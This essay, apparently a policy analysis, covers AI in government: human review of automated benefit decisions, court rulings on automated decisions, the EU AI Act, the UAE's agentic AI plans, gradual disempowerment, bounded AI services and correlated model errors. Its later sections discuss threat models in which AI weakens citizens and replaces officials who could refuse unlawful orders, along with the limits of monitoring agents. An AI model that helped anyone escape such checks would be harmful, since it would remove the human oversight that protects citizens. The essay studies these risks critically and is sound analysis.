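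Wuttke and colleagues fear "failure by success", in which AI's early benefits encourage governments to use it more widely until citizens notice the risks and withdraw their support. The experiment supports only part of this. It shows how people react when they read about a risk in a hypothetical scenario, but not whether they would notice one in daily life or whether their reaction would last beyond the survey.

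Reviewers' dependence on AI matters whatever the public thinks of it. An official who has only ever approved AI recommendations may never learn to assess a disability claim without them. After ten years, the agency could still have a person approving every case but few staff able to tell when a recommendation should be refused. It could prevent this by having staff decide some cases before they see the recommendation, which would also show how often they reach the same decision independently.

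### What counts as a decision in law

Whether someone can challenge an automated result often depends on what the law counts as the decision. Courts in Europe and Australia have answered that question very differently.

In the European case, a bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would not count as having made a decision and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

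In the Australian case, Pintarich, the tax office sent a taxpayer a letter in 2014 offering to settle a debt for about A$839,000, including interest. An official had entered details into a computer system that generated the letter from a template, but had not read it before it went out. After the taxpayer paid, the tax office asked for more interest, arguing that nobody had decided to waive it.

In 2018 the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but it did not express any such conclusion. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the law should recognise that machines increasingly produce outcomes without a person first reaching a conclusion. He also thought an authority should not be able to disown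 a letter so easily.

Suppose software recommends stopping disability payments in 200 cases, and an official approves the whole batch without opening any of them. The software's recommendation may already be the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA, because the official relies on it so heavily. A claimant could then contest the result and ask for a person to reconsider the case. Under the reasoning in Pintarich, there may have been no decision at all, because nobody thought about any claimant. This might leave a claimant with nothing to appeal against, although courts have other ways to stop an agency acting without legal authority.

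The European test comes closer to measuring who has real authority, because it depends on how much the output influences the result. But the court did not say how much influence is "strong", so an agency whose officials overturn 3% of recommendations could argue either way. The two courts were also interpreting different laws, and neither was setting out a general theory of decisions.

The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating how people supervise AI. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Developers must design them so that the people in charge can:

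- understand the system's capabilities and limits, and watch for signs of failure
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, two qualified people must normally confirm the match separately before anybody acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to have it supervised by people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

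These rules address information, competence and the power to refuse. They do not set a minimum time for each case or expressly protect officials whose managers think they refuse too often. A court might read the word "support" as covering both.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit claims and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay fits a trend of relaxing rules to encourage innovation, which *Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) had already identified in the EU, the United States and China. Data protection law, including the SCHUFA ruling, still applies in the meantime.

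The AI Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment and do not materially influence its outcome. An agency could be tempted to claim this exemption because an official gives the final approval. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, which probably include most software that scores benefit claimants.

### The Emirates' plan and an American official's doubts

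While the EU was postponing its rules, the United Arab Emirates announced the most ambitious plan for AI in government so far. On 23 April, the government said it would move 50% of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the state news agency WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid reveals new UAE government framework to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). The same day, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", as quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*.

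The first systems were more modest. In May the government launched four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) describes them mostly as helping staff, for example by finding information for employees who answer customers. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes the Cabinet AI Advisor, which the government introduced in September. Its 32 AI assistants analyse proposed policies and laws and make recommendations to ministers. By the definitions used here, the advisor is an analyst, although a minister with 30 items on the agenda may find its recommendations hard to reject.

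The official language changed as well. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* quotes Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the project's national committee, as saying that agentic AI "does not replace people". WAM's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) reports that the core principle at an August workshop for more than 100 federal officials was "human leads, AI enables". The policy may have changed, or officials may just be describing the same policy more carefully. Both a minister who sets an agent's goal and reads a monthly report and an official who checks every case could claim to lead it.

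In November the Cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, on which federal bodies will develop and run their agents. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists the targets:

- agentic AI in 50% of government operations, services and procedures
- training for 80,000 federal employees
- at least 90% of agentic systems on secure government infrastructure
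- at least 50% less time to carry out operations and develop strategies
- a 90% improvement in the quality and accuracy of outputs

None of these targets covers how many decisions a person should check or how often staff overrule an agent. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that seventeen national and international partners have joined FedAI. The platform will therefore still depend partly on outside suppliers.

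The incentives work against careful review. The government said in April that it would assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new system. A director whose staff spend ten minutes on each case, and often refuse, will find it hard to halve processing times. Training could make those staff more competent, but it will not give them more time. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan "reckless" and speed of adoption "a vendor's metric". They wrote soon after the announcement, however, and the Emirati government could still correct its mistakes if it introduces agents in phases and assesses each phase, as it promised.

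Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that cuts to staff and contract support had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He proposed letting the AI tools "do the work, and then report back to us" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the US border agency, spoke in favour of keeping humans in the loop.

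Rojas was giving his own view on IT, not announcing a policy on benefits, although his department oversees the food assistance programme that Gosciak and colleagues studied. He also said that agents should have minimal privileges, and that an agency should let them run without a person only if it manages risk well and monitors its networks continuously.

These safeguards do more for security than for fairness. They could stop an agent from opening a payroll database it has no reason to use. But an agent that refuses a valid claim might use only the files and permissions it is supposed to have, so network monitoring would show nothing unusual.

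### Checking fewer cases properly

If an agency cannot pay people to check every case well, it can use the same staff time to check fewer cases more carefully. Officials spent 25 working days on 10,000 cases, at 72 seconds each. In the same time, they could spend ten minutes on each of 1,200 cases. Suppose they catch four in five errors at that pace. If they choose the cases at random, the 1,200 will contain about 60 errors and they will catch 48, fewer than the 100 they caught by rushing through everything. If they can pick cases in which errors are three times as common, the 1,200 will contain 180 errors and they will catch 144.

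The benefit therefore depends on knowing where errors are likely, such as in claims with conflicting records or unusual working patterns. As with inspections of firms, the agency should also check some cases at random to find errors it did not expect. Robodebt's formula was wrong for almost anyone with an irregular income, and checking a small random sample against payslips would have revealed this within weeks.

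Another approach is for officials to review only the decisions that could do the most harm. If 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs recommend refusing or stopping a payment, officials would have six minutes for each. The software could approve the other 8,000 claims by itself. Some of those approvals would be wrong, and the agency might later demand repayment, so a person would need to review each of those demands too.

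Under either approach, most people would get a result that no official had considered. They would need a quick way to reach someone who could change it, and the agency would have to explain how in its letters. Staff would also need time to handle these requests. If 5% of the 8,800 people outside the targeted sample asked for a ten-minute review, the reviews would take one official about nine working days.

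## Who gains and who loses power inside the state

When software decides most cases without an official considering them, the results depend on the people who wrote its rules. Power therefore moves from the staff who handle cases to the staff who design systems. This happened in some agencies long before modern AI. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the shift in Dutch student grants and speeding fines.

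### How discretion moved from officials to designers

The officials who first ran Dutch student grants were what political scientists call street-level bureaucrats, meaning that they dealt with citizens directly and had plenty of discretion. They judged whether an applicant was gifted and poor enough, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were doing. They might also give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. If the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he might decide that the student could pay for his own education.

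The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. To automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it, which left officials less and less to judge. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a detailed new law in 1986, staff mainly entered data from forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

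From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own data, and the agency linked its computers to those of the tax authorities and municipalities. The typists' jobs began to disappear too. The agency was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, in which software handles routine cases alone and the staff design, maintain or answer questions about the software.

Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer who stopped a driver could give a warning instead of a ticket, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge heard the cases of drivers who still refused to pay. Under a new law and computer system, cameras photographed number plates and a central agency sent out fixed fines. Prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine if a driver proved that a road sign was missing.

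Discretion remained in both systems, because somebody had to turn the law into exact instructions. The designers of the student grant software wrote a formula for travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation of the law. A designer who misreads a rule affects every student in the country, not only the students a single official would have handled.

Bovens and Zouridis apply their account only to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, ideally under laws with an "if this, then that" structure. The account fits an agency that calculates grants by formula better than it fits a school or a hospital. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later extended it to organisations that use data science to decide where to put resources and when to intervene. With language models, even the designers may not have chosen how the software applies a vague term.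 This probably happened when DOGE asked ChatGPT which grants related to diversity.

### What Dutch food inspectors reported

If this account is right, officials who work with such software should feel they have less discretion and therefore apply the rules more strictly. In *Automation and discretion*, de Boer and Raaphorst (2021) tested this idea with 549 inspectors from the Dutch food and product safety authority. In autumn 2018, 82 of the inspectors used INSPECT, software that turned their observations into a verdict on a business, including any fine. Those 82 needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict.

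The survey measured how strictly inspectors applied the rules, how much they explained the rules and weighed circumstances, and how much they considered other people's opinions, such as those of fellow inspectors. INSPECT users were slightly stricter than other inspectors and, contrary to the researchers' expectations, paid slightly more attention to other people's opinions. The survey found no clear difference between the groups in how much they explained rules and weighed circumstances.

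INSPECT users also felt that they had less discretion, but this did not explain why they were stricter. In standardised units, the link between INSPECT and strictness was 0.096, and the part through perceived discretion was −0.001. De Boer and Raaphorst suggest that such systems may nudge inspectors towards the rules because they have to fit what they see into a form. If so, asking officials how much discretion they feel they have is a poor way to measure how much software influences them.

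The evidence is fairly weak, however. Only the result for strictness is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while the results for perceived discretion and other people's opinions are significant only at the 10% level. The survey compared users with non-users at one point in time, so the two groups may have differed before INSPECT arrived. It also measured perceived discretion with a single question, about whether the enforcement policy felt like a harness. INSPECT still relied on human observations, so the study covers officials who work with a computer system and can't show what happens when one replaces them. The government stopped developing INSPECT in April 2019 because of its cost and poor management.

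Other research also suggests that the effect depends on the type of work. Ranerup, in *Digital discretion*, reports a study of a Norwegian court where technology did not unduly influence discretion, partly because the cases were socially complex. Busch and Henriksen, in *Digital discretion*, reviewed 44 articles and concluded that software which guides or replaces officials' judgement can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. For example, software prevents a student grant officer from penalising a girl because she can sew, but the officer also stops calling to ask how she is doing.

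### Who stands to win or lose, and what could reverse it

**Heads of government** gain power when software applies their decisions in every office, without a chain of officials who can delay or reinterpret them. If a prime minister orders stricter checks on rent claims, forty districts might each interpret the order differently, whereas a shared system could apply the change everywhere overnight. But a prime minister who does not understand the system and sees only its summaries may have handed real authority to the people who configured it.

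**Senior officials** have influence because they know more than their ministers. They would lose some of that influence if a minister had an independent AI analyst to check their advice, but would keep it if they chose the analyst's data and criteria themselves. Their control over middle managers could grow either way. If software assigns cases, a manager can't give the easy ones to a friend, or a delicate one to the inspector who would handle it best.

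**Technical staff** get their power from translating vague law into exact instructions, often before anyone outside notices that there was a choice. Bovens and Zouridis propose that agencies publish their decision trees and checklists. If the system has readable rules, a claimants' group could then find the one it disputes and go to court, but a published language model would help the group much less.

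If **suppliers** employ the designers, some of this power leaves the state. Suppose a minister wants to relax a rule on savings, and the supplier says the change will cost €2 million and take six months. The minister may give up, and the supplier's terms will then have determined social policy. A ministry that owns the code and employs people who can alter it is in a much stronger position, even if it still buys most of its software.

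**Legislatures** could gain, because software can apply a precise law exactly as they wrote it. But when a law uses a vague term, such as "reasonable" travel expenses, the software needs a formula, and members don't usually vote on that. Bovens and Zouridis regard building such a system as a form of legislation. They want parliament to see the policy choices in the software before new rules take effect, and an audit office or a separate supervisor to inspect the systems afterwards. Parliament would also need its own technical staff, or it would depend on each agency to explain that agency's software.

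**Courts** hear fewer cases when the law no longer requires a judge and few people appeal, as with Dutch speeding fines. But each case they do hear can matter more. If a formula has wrongly refused grants to 20,000 students, one ruling could help all of them, but only if a student discovers that the formula caused the refusal and the agency applies the ruling to people who never sued.

**Local authorities** lose power when a national system makes choices they used to make. As the headquarters model suggested, their position is weak if the ministry also controls their money. They could keep some power by setting part of the system themselves, such as how much weight it gives to villagers' travel time, and by raising enough tax to pay for their own choices.

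Whether **citizens** gain or lose depends largely on how well their circumstances fit the standard categories. The girl who could sew would have done better under fixed rules, while a driver rushing a child to hospital would have done better with a police officer. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which allow exceptions when a result is plainly unjust, and a guarantee that staff will assess a person's situation on request. These measures would restore some of what citizens lose, but mostly for those who know they can ask.

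### When a state no longer needs its people

AI could also weaken citizens as a whole, whoever wins inside the government. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument about the economy, culture and the state. For the state, it has roughly these steps:

1. States serve their people's interests to some extent, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
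2. They do so partly because of elections, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff the army and the police, and obey most laws voluntarily.
3. AI could take over much of this work, so states would need people less.
4. A state that needs people less has less reason to heed them and pays a lower price for ignoring them.
5. The economy and culture will not make up for the loss, because AI will weaken people's influence there too.

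On this argument, citizens lose leverage, possibly permanently, even if no AI system malfunctions or rebels. Each system could do exactly what its users ask while the state as a whole drifts away from what people want.

Workers would have less leverage over a government that relied less on them for revenue. Suppose a government raises €100 billion a year, €80 billion of it from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. Strikes that halved that €80 billion for a year would cost the government €40 billion. If €90 billion of the total came from AI companies' profits and only €10 billion from workers, the same strikes would cost €5 billion, and the government could more easily wait for them to end.

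The historical claim is plausible but incomplete. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers, and that investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. Yet rulers depended on serfs and enslaved people for centuries without giving them a vote. Being useful gives people power only if they can withhold what the state needs, for example by striking, emigrating or refusing to enlist.

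It is less certain that AI will replace most human work rather than make people more productive. According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers' share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, despite several waves of automation. They argue AI is different because it could compete with people in nearly all mental work, including the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into.

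Even then, the state would depend on the companies that own the AI and the engineers who keep the data centres running, and they would gain the leverage that taxpayers had lost. If the state taxed those companies and paid every citizen an income, people would not be poor, but they would depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

### How far the comparison with oil states holds

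Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on their people. Such a government can spend without persuading taxpayers, and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. They use the comparison to illustrate their argument but do not test it.

Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil money may therefore do more to keep autocrats in power than to undermine established democracies. Political scientists also disagree about how much oil explains, because many oil-rich countries had weak parliaments or none before they found it.

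Oil also lies under a country's territory, where the government can own or tax it, but AI profits may go to a foreign company. If people in a country without AI companies lost their jobs, the government might have neither wages nor profits to tax. It would be short of money, unlike an oil state, and would have to bargain with foreign companies or their governments.

In another respect, the comparison with oil states understates the danger, because rulers with oil revenue still need people to serve as soldiers. Many oil states subsidise fuel and create public jobs, presumably because their rulers still fear an angry population or a disloyal army. If AI could do the work of the police and the army as well as provide the revenue, rulers would have less to fear from either.

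If taxes on ordinary people come to provide a smaller share of revenue in established democracies, researchers could examine whether those governments become less responsive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest related measures for the economy, such as AI's share of national output and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

### Resistance, votes and courts

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. The scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies using their wealth to weaken regulation, but none that slows the process down. But people, he argues, interpret what is happening, organise and resist. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811–1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled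 professionals, who may be better at organising.

He also expects political systems to diverge. The European Union might use its tradition of workers' rights and social security to soften the loss of jobs, while China's Communist Party could control the spread of AI directly. Countries would then not all suffer the "global and permanent" loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect convergence instead: states competing for military and economic power may feel forced to copy whichever rival relies most on AI. But Norway's experience with oil suggests that existing institutions can matter a great deal.

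The history of resistance supports Jedlička's argument less well. He acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI may reduce that need. People would therefore have a better chance of protecting their position before AI can replace them than afterwards. Jedlička also doesn't expect resistance to lead to a good outcome. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity".

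Another reply is that people's votes count equally, and courts hear their claims, whether or not they work or pay tax. Democracies spend heavily on retired people, probably in part because they vote. Citizens without jobs could also elect a government that taxed AI companies on their behalf.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections may continue but matter less if politicians rely on AI to draft laws and to tell them what the law is. They also think a state that needs its citizens less would lose less by taking away their rights. The disagreement then depends on why a government obeys a court or leaves office after losing an election. It does so partly out of habit and respect for the law, and partly because officials and soldiers might refuse to serve one that didn't.

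### Rulers and the people who carry out their orders

Even dictators have needed people to make arrests, guard prisons and keep records. These people can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems that remain under control do not build their own power bases, take bribes or challenge a ruler out of conviction. A ruler who used them would therefore need fewer willing subordinates.

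If AI reduces the number of officials needed to carry out an unlawful order, there are fewer people who might refuse. Suppose the order fails if anyone refuses, and each official independently has a 2% chance of refusing. The chance that everyone complies is about 13% if the order needs 100 officials and 82% if it needs ten. The exact numbers mean little, because real officials influence one another and a ruler can replace a few who refuse.

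The cancelled humanities grants were a small example. Without ChatGPT, DOGE's two staff members would probably have needed many more people to read the grants, any of whom might have protested. A judge, rather than reluctant colleagues, eventually checked their decision.

Officials who refuse orders do not always protect the public. Some also ignore lawful orders, shield their friends and take bribes. A government elected to close tax loopholes could use AI to bypass officials who want to keep them open, and its voters might well approve.

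Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders too, but someone would have to tell it what is unlawful, which is often disputed during a constitutional crisis. A law could instead require people from separate institutions to approve any use of force. This would restore part of the check if they had the time and freedom to say no.

### A state that is too strong or too weak

AI might make a state oppressive or leave it unable to govern. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers both dangers from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that performs at least as well as nine in ten skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. The paper borrows Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain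 the state. Outside the corridor, the state either suppresses people's freedom or fails to protect their rights and keep the peace.

Easier monitoring tends to give the state too much power. AI could watch every camera feed continuously, allowing the authorities to punish offences they used to overlook. In 2022 the US road safety regulator required Tesla to recall driving software that rolled slowly through junctions instead of stopping. Human drivers often do the same when a junction is empty, and the police seldom punish them. Bullock and colleagues warn that perfect enforcement of such laws could be oppressive, although it might also push legislators to repeal rules that nobody wants fully enforced.

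AI can also help people avoid the state. They could use it to create complicated financial structures or false identities, and billions of AI agents acting for users could produce more activity than regulators can follow. Private organisations that coordinate thousands of agents might outperform public ones. People who came to rely on these private organisations for what the state used to provide might see less reason to pay taxes or obey officials.

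A state can have too much power over some people and too little over others. The US tax agency uses automated audits by letter for people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules. This has contributed to their high audit rate, which disproportionately affects Black single mothers. High earners' returns are harder to automate. Bullock and colleagues think more capable AI could examine complex returns and stop treating small discrepancies as grounds for an audit. But high earners could also use AI to make their returns more complex.

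Better detection strengthens a state only if someone acts on it. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department had no clear process for using this information, and its response was slow and inconsistent.

Privacy tools could let the state do its work without seeing everything about a person. A benefit agency, for example, could confirm that a claimant's savings are below the limit without learning where she shops. Bullock and colleagues favour such tools but recognise that criminals could use them too, so they suggest legal powers to break the protection in narrowly defined circumstances. A judge could approve each use of those powers. This safeguard would be much stronger if the software could not open a file without the judge's key than if it only recorded that the police had opened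 the file without approval.

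## Many AI services making decisions of worldwide reach

A judge can restrain the police in her own country, but no court or parliament controls what fifty governments do together. Some outcomes affect the entire world even though nobody chooses them as a whole. The world price of rice, for example, depends on what many governments and traders decide, and none of them can set it alone.

AI could take over many decisions that have worldwide effects. Suppose fifty agriculture ministries each use an AI service to decide how much grain to buy, store and export. Each service may do its job well, but together they help determine the price of bread in countries that use none of them. In cases like this, several AI services make or strongly influence separate decisions whose combined effect crosses borders, and nobody is responsible for choosing that combined effect.

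Companies, as well as governments, can contribute to such outcomes. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) mentions an AI system that the International Chamber of Commerce launched to advise its members on negotiating trade agreements and contracts. If businesses in sixty countries asked one system which clauses to demand, some clauses could become standard without any legislature having discussed them. Srivastava and Bullock expect technology companies to cooperate with states on some matters and compete with them on others, but not to replace them.

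For now this is mostly a possibility, since governments use AI far more for routine services than for policy, but some have begun to plan for it. The Australian Government's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) separately covers general-purpose agents in "polycentric governance", where several authorities share control and none has the final say.

### Bounded services instead of one general agent

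Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed picturing very advanced AI as a collection of services. Researchers who worried about such AI had previously pictured it as a single agent with its own goals. LessWrong's *AI Services* explains that each service would have limited resources and time for its task. Some services would help people develop new ones.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translation system might need to know a lot about history, psychology and chemistry. But its task ends once it has translated the text, so developers have no reason to give it plans for the future.

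Drexler argues that people could control services more easily than one general agent. Developers can separate building a service from using it, so the finished product stays the same while they test it. Training a system hard for one task also tends to concentrate its computing on that task. And people can use different services to check one another, though Drexler regards diversity among the systems as essential to such checks. For example, a ministry could have one system forecast the harvest, another propose purchases and a third look for mistakes, and it could replace the forecaster without changing the other two.

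Drexler warned that people could use AI services to do harm or to build a dangerous general agent, and that linked services might begin to behave like an agent nobody had designed. He thought systems told to make as much money as possible would be particularly difficult to manage.

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently from what he expected. He seems to be half right. Companies do sell AI for limited tasks, but the same general-purpose model often runs many of those services, which weakens the diversity his checks depend on. Governments have also started buying agents that pursue a goal through many steps, and these are less clearly bounded than a translation tool.

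### When ten agencies share one model

Suppose ten agencies in different countries each face a 5% chance of a serious fault in their software. The faults might be independent, or the agencies might all use the same model, so that either all ten have the fault or none do.

| | Independent faults | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that all ten fail | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
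| Chance that none fails | 60% | 95% |

The average is the same, but the shared model makes both extremes far more likely. Even a little sharing has a large effect. If a fifth of each agency's risk came from a common component and the rest from its own software, all ten would fail together in about 1% of cases.

Whether sharing a model is worse depends on how the agencies' failures combine. If the agencies issue parking permits, one city's mistakes do not affect another's, so the total harm is the same on average with or without a shared model. If they are medicines regulators assessing the same drug, one that spots a danger can warn the others, so all ten failing at once is much worse. If they license laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, where a single bad licence could start a pandemic, the shared model is safer because the chance of at least one failure is 5% instead of 40%.

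A shared model can also do harm without any fault or sudden shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, there are cases where each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

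In an invented example, two hospitals each want to hire one surgeon, and two of the three applicants are good. A hospital's own interviews rank the weak applicant first in 10% of cases, second in 40% and last in 50%. The software never ranks the weak applicant first, but ranks them second in 39% of cases. The table gives a hospital's chance of hiring the weak applicant.

| | Other hospital interviews | Other hospital uses software |
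|---|---|---|
| This hospital interviews | 18.5% | 20% |
| This hospital uses software | 8.8% | 19.5% |

Software is the better choice in both columns, so both hospitals adopt it and end up at 19.5%, slightly worse than the 18.5% they had when both held interviews. When they share a ranking, the hospital that chooses second has to take the applicant the software ranked second, even if that ranking is a mistake. With separate interviews, that hospital would have assessed the applicants afresh.

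This effect requires rivals who want the same thing. Governments compete for nurses, vaccines and grain, but two countries that use the same software to assess their own taxpayers are not competing. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers follow shared advice or their own interests, and concludes that a shared algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the market it models. It leaves open whether this holds in other models.

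### How often different models make the same mistakes

Agencies could try to avoid shared faults by buying from different suppliers. This works only if the suppliers' models make different mistakes.

Software engineers have known for decades that independently written versions of a program can fail together. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that showed this. Language models have even more in common, because their developers train them on much of the same text and copy one another's methods.

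Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, against 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. For 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two agencies that each buy the best model they can find may therefore end up making similar mistakes.

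Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but others would have had nowhere left to apply. If several countries' systems misjudged a refugee in the same way, the refugee would be in a similar position.

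More recent models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies, were right 91–93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

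To show what this does to a vote, Hossain and colleagues use the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

in which n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges the result is about 1.4, meaning that their combined votes carry roughly as much independent information as 1.4 judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1.8. The formula describes how much evidence the votes contain, not how often the majority is right, and the three models' majority was right 93% of the time.

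Models might agree on a wrong answer just because the mistake is easy to make. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by measuring how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. To try to predict which pairs of models would fail together, they gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and compared the replies using file-compression software, since two texts with similar patterns compress better together.

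On ten separate sets of questions, the corrected score for shared wrong answers was 0.167 for the pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for the pairs that differed most. Differences in the replies' meaning did not predict this score on their own. An agency therefore can't tell just by reading two models' answers whether they make independent mistakes. However, the results are correlations between pairs of models, and Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a larger group more reliable.

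Two specialised studies come closer to public decisions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions that legal experts had checked. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and the worst 57.7%. When the models had to write their own answers, though, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. A court could not have solved that problem just by changing supplier, although the scores do not show whether the models made the same mistakes. The models had no internet access, so a court that gave them the statutes would probably get better answers.

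*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven medical AI systems on 32 difficult cases. All seven missed the same hidden second fracture on one hip X-ray. Overall, pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures had been independent. The gap is modest, but the paper concludes from it that asking a second vendor "is not really a second opinion".

Some pairs of models do differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far several models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Claude's and Gemini's scores had a correlation of only 0.12, while a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. A buyer can't tell from the suppliers' names whether two models differ, so it has to measure this on its own task.

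### Rice bans and the flash crash

AI services can also cause trouble when each works properly, because their decisions can combine badly. Governments' decisions did so without AI in the rice crisis of 2007–2008. India, one of the largest exporters, restricted exports of ordinary rice in October 2007 to keep food cheap at home. Vietnam and other exporters imposed limits too, while importers such as the Philippines hurried to buy. The export price of Thai rice roughly tripled in about six months, to around $1,000 a tonne, although the world's harvest had not failed. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that changes in governments' trade barriers caused about 45% of the rise in the world price between 2006 and 2008.

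Suppose ten countries each export 3 million tonnes of rice, and each 1% cut in total exports raises the world price by 4%. If one country holds back a fifth of its exports, the total falls by 2% and the price rises by 8%. That country's shoppers gain because more rice stays at home. If all ten do the same, the price rises by 80%, and importing countries have to pay it. No exporter can solve the problem by lifting its own limits, because its people would face a high world price while the other nine countries kept their limits in place.

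AI would make such a spiral faster. Ministers took months to react to one another in 2007 and 2008, but software with permission to suspend export licences could react within minutes.

The effect of similar software is less obvious, because differences between systems help only if they interrupt the chain of export bans. Suppose each ban adds 5 percentage points to the price rise, and all ten ministries' systems ban exports once the price has risen by 25%. A bad harvest that raises the price by 5% then sets off no bans, but one that raises it by 25% sets off all ten, and the price ends up 75% higher. If five of the systems instead had a threshold of 100%, the second shock would end in a rise of 50%. But varied thresholds can also make things worse. If they are spaced at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50%, the 5% shock is enough to set off every ban in turn.

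AI could also make other governments' actions harder to interpret. A ministry that sees a neighbour suspend exports needs to know whether the neighbour expects a shortage, wants to pressure buyers or has a software fault. If the neighbour's officials don't know either, the ministry may assume the worst and impose its own ban.

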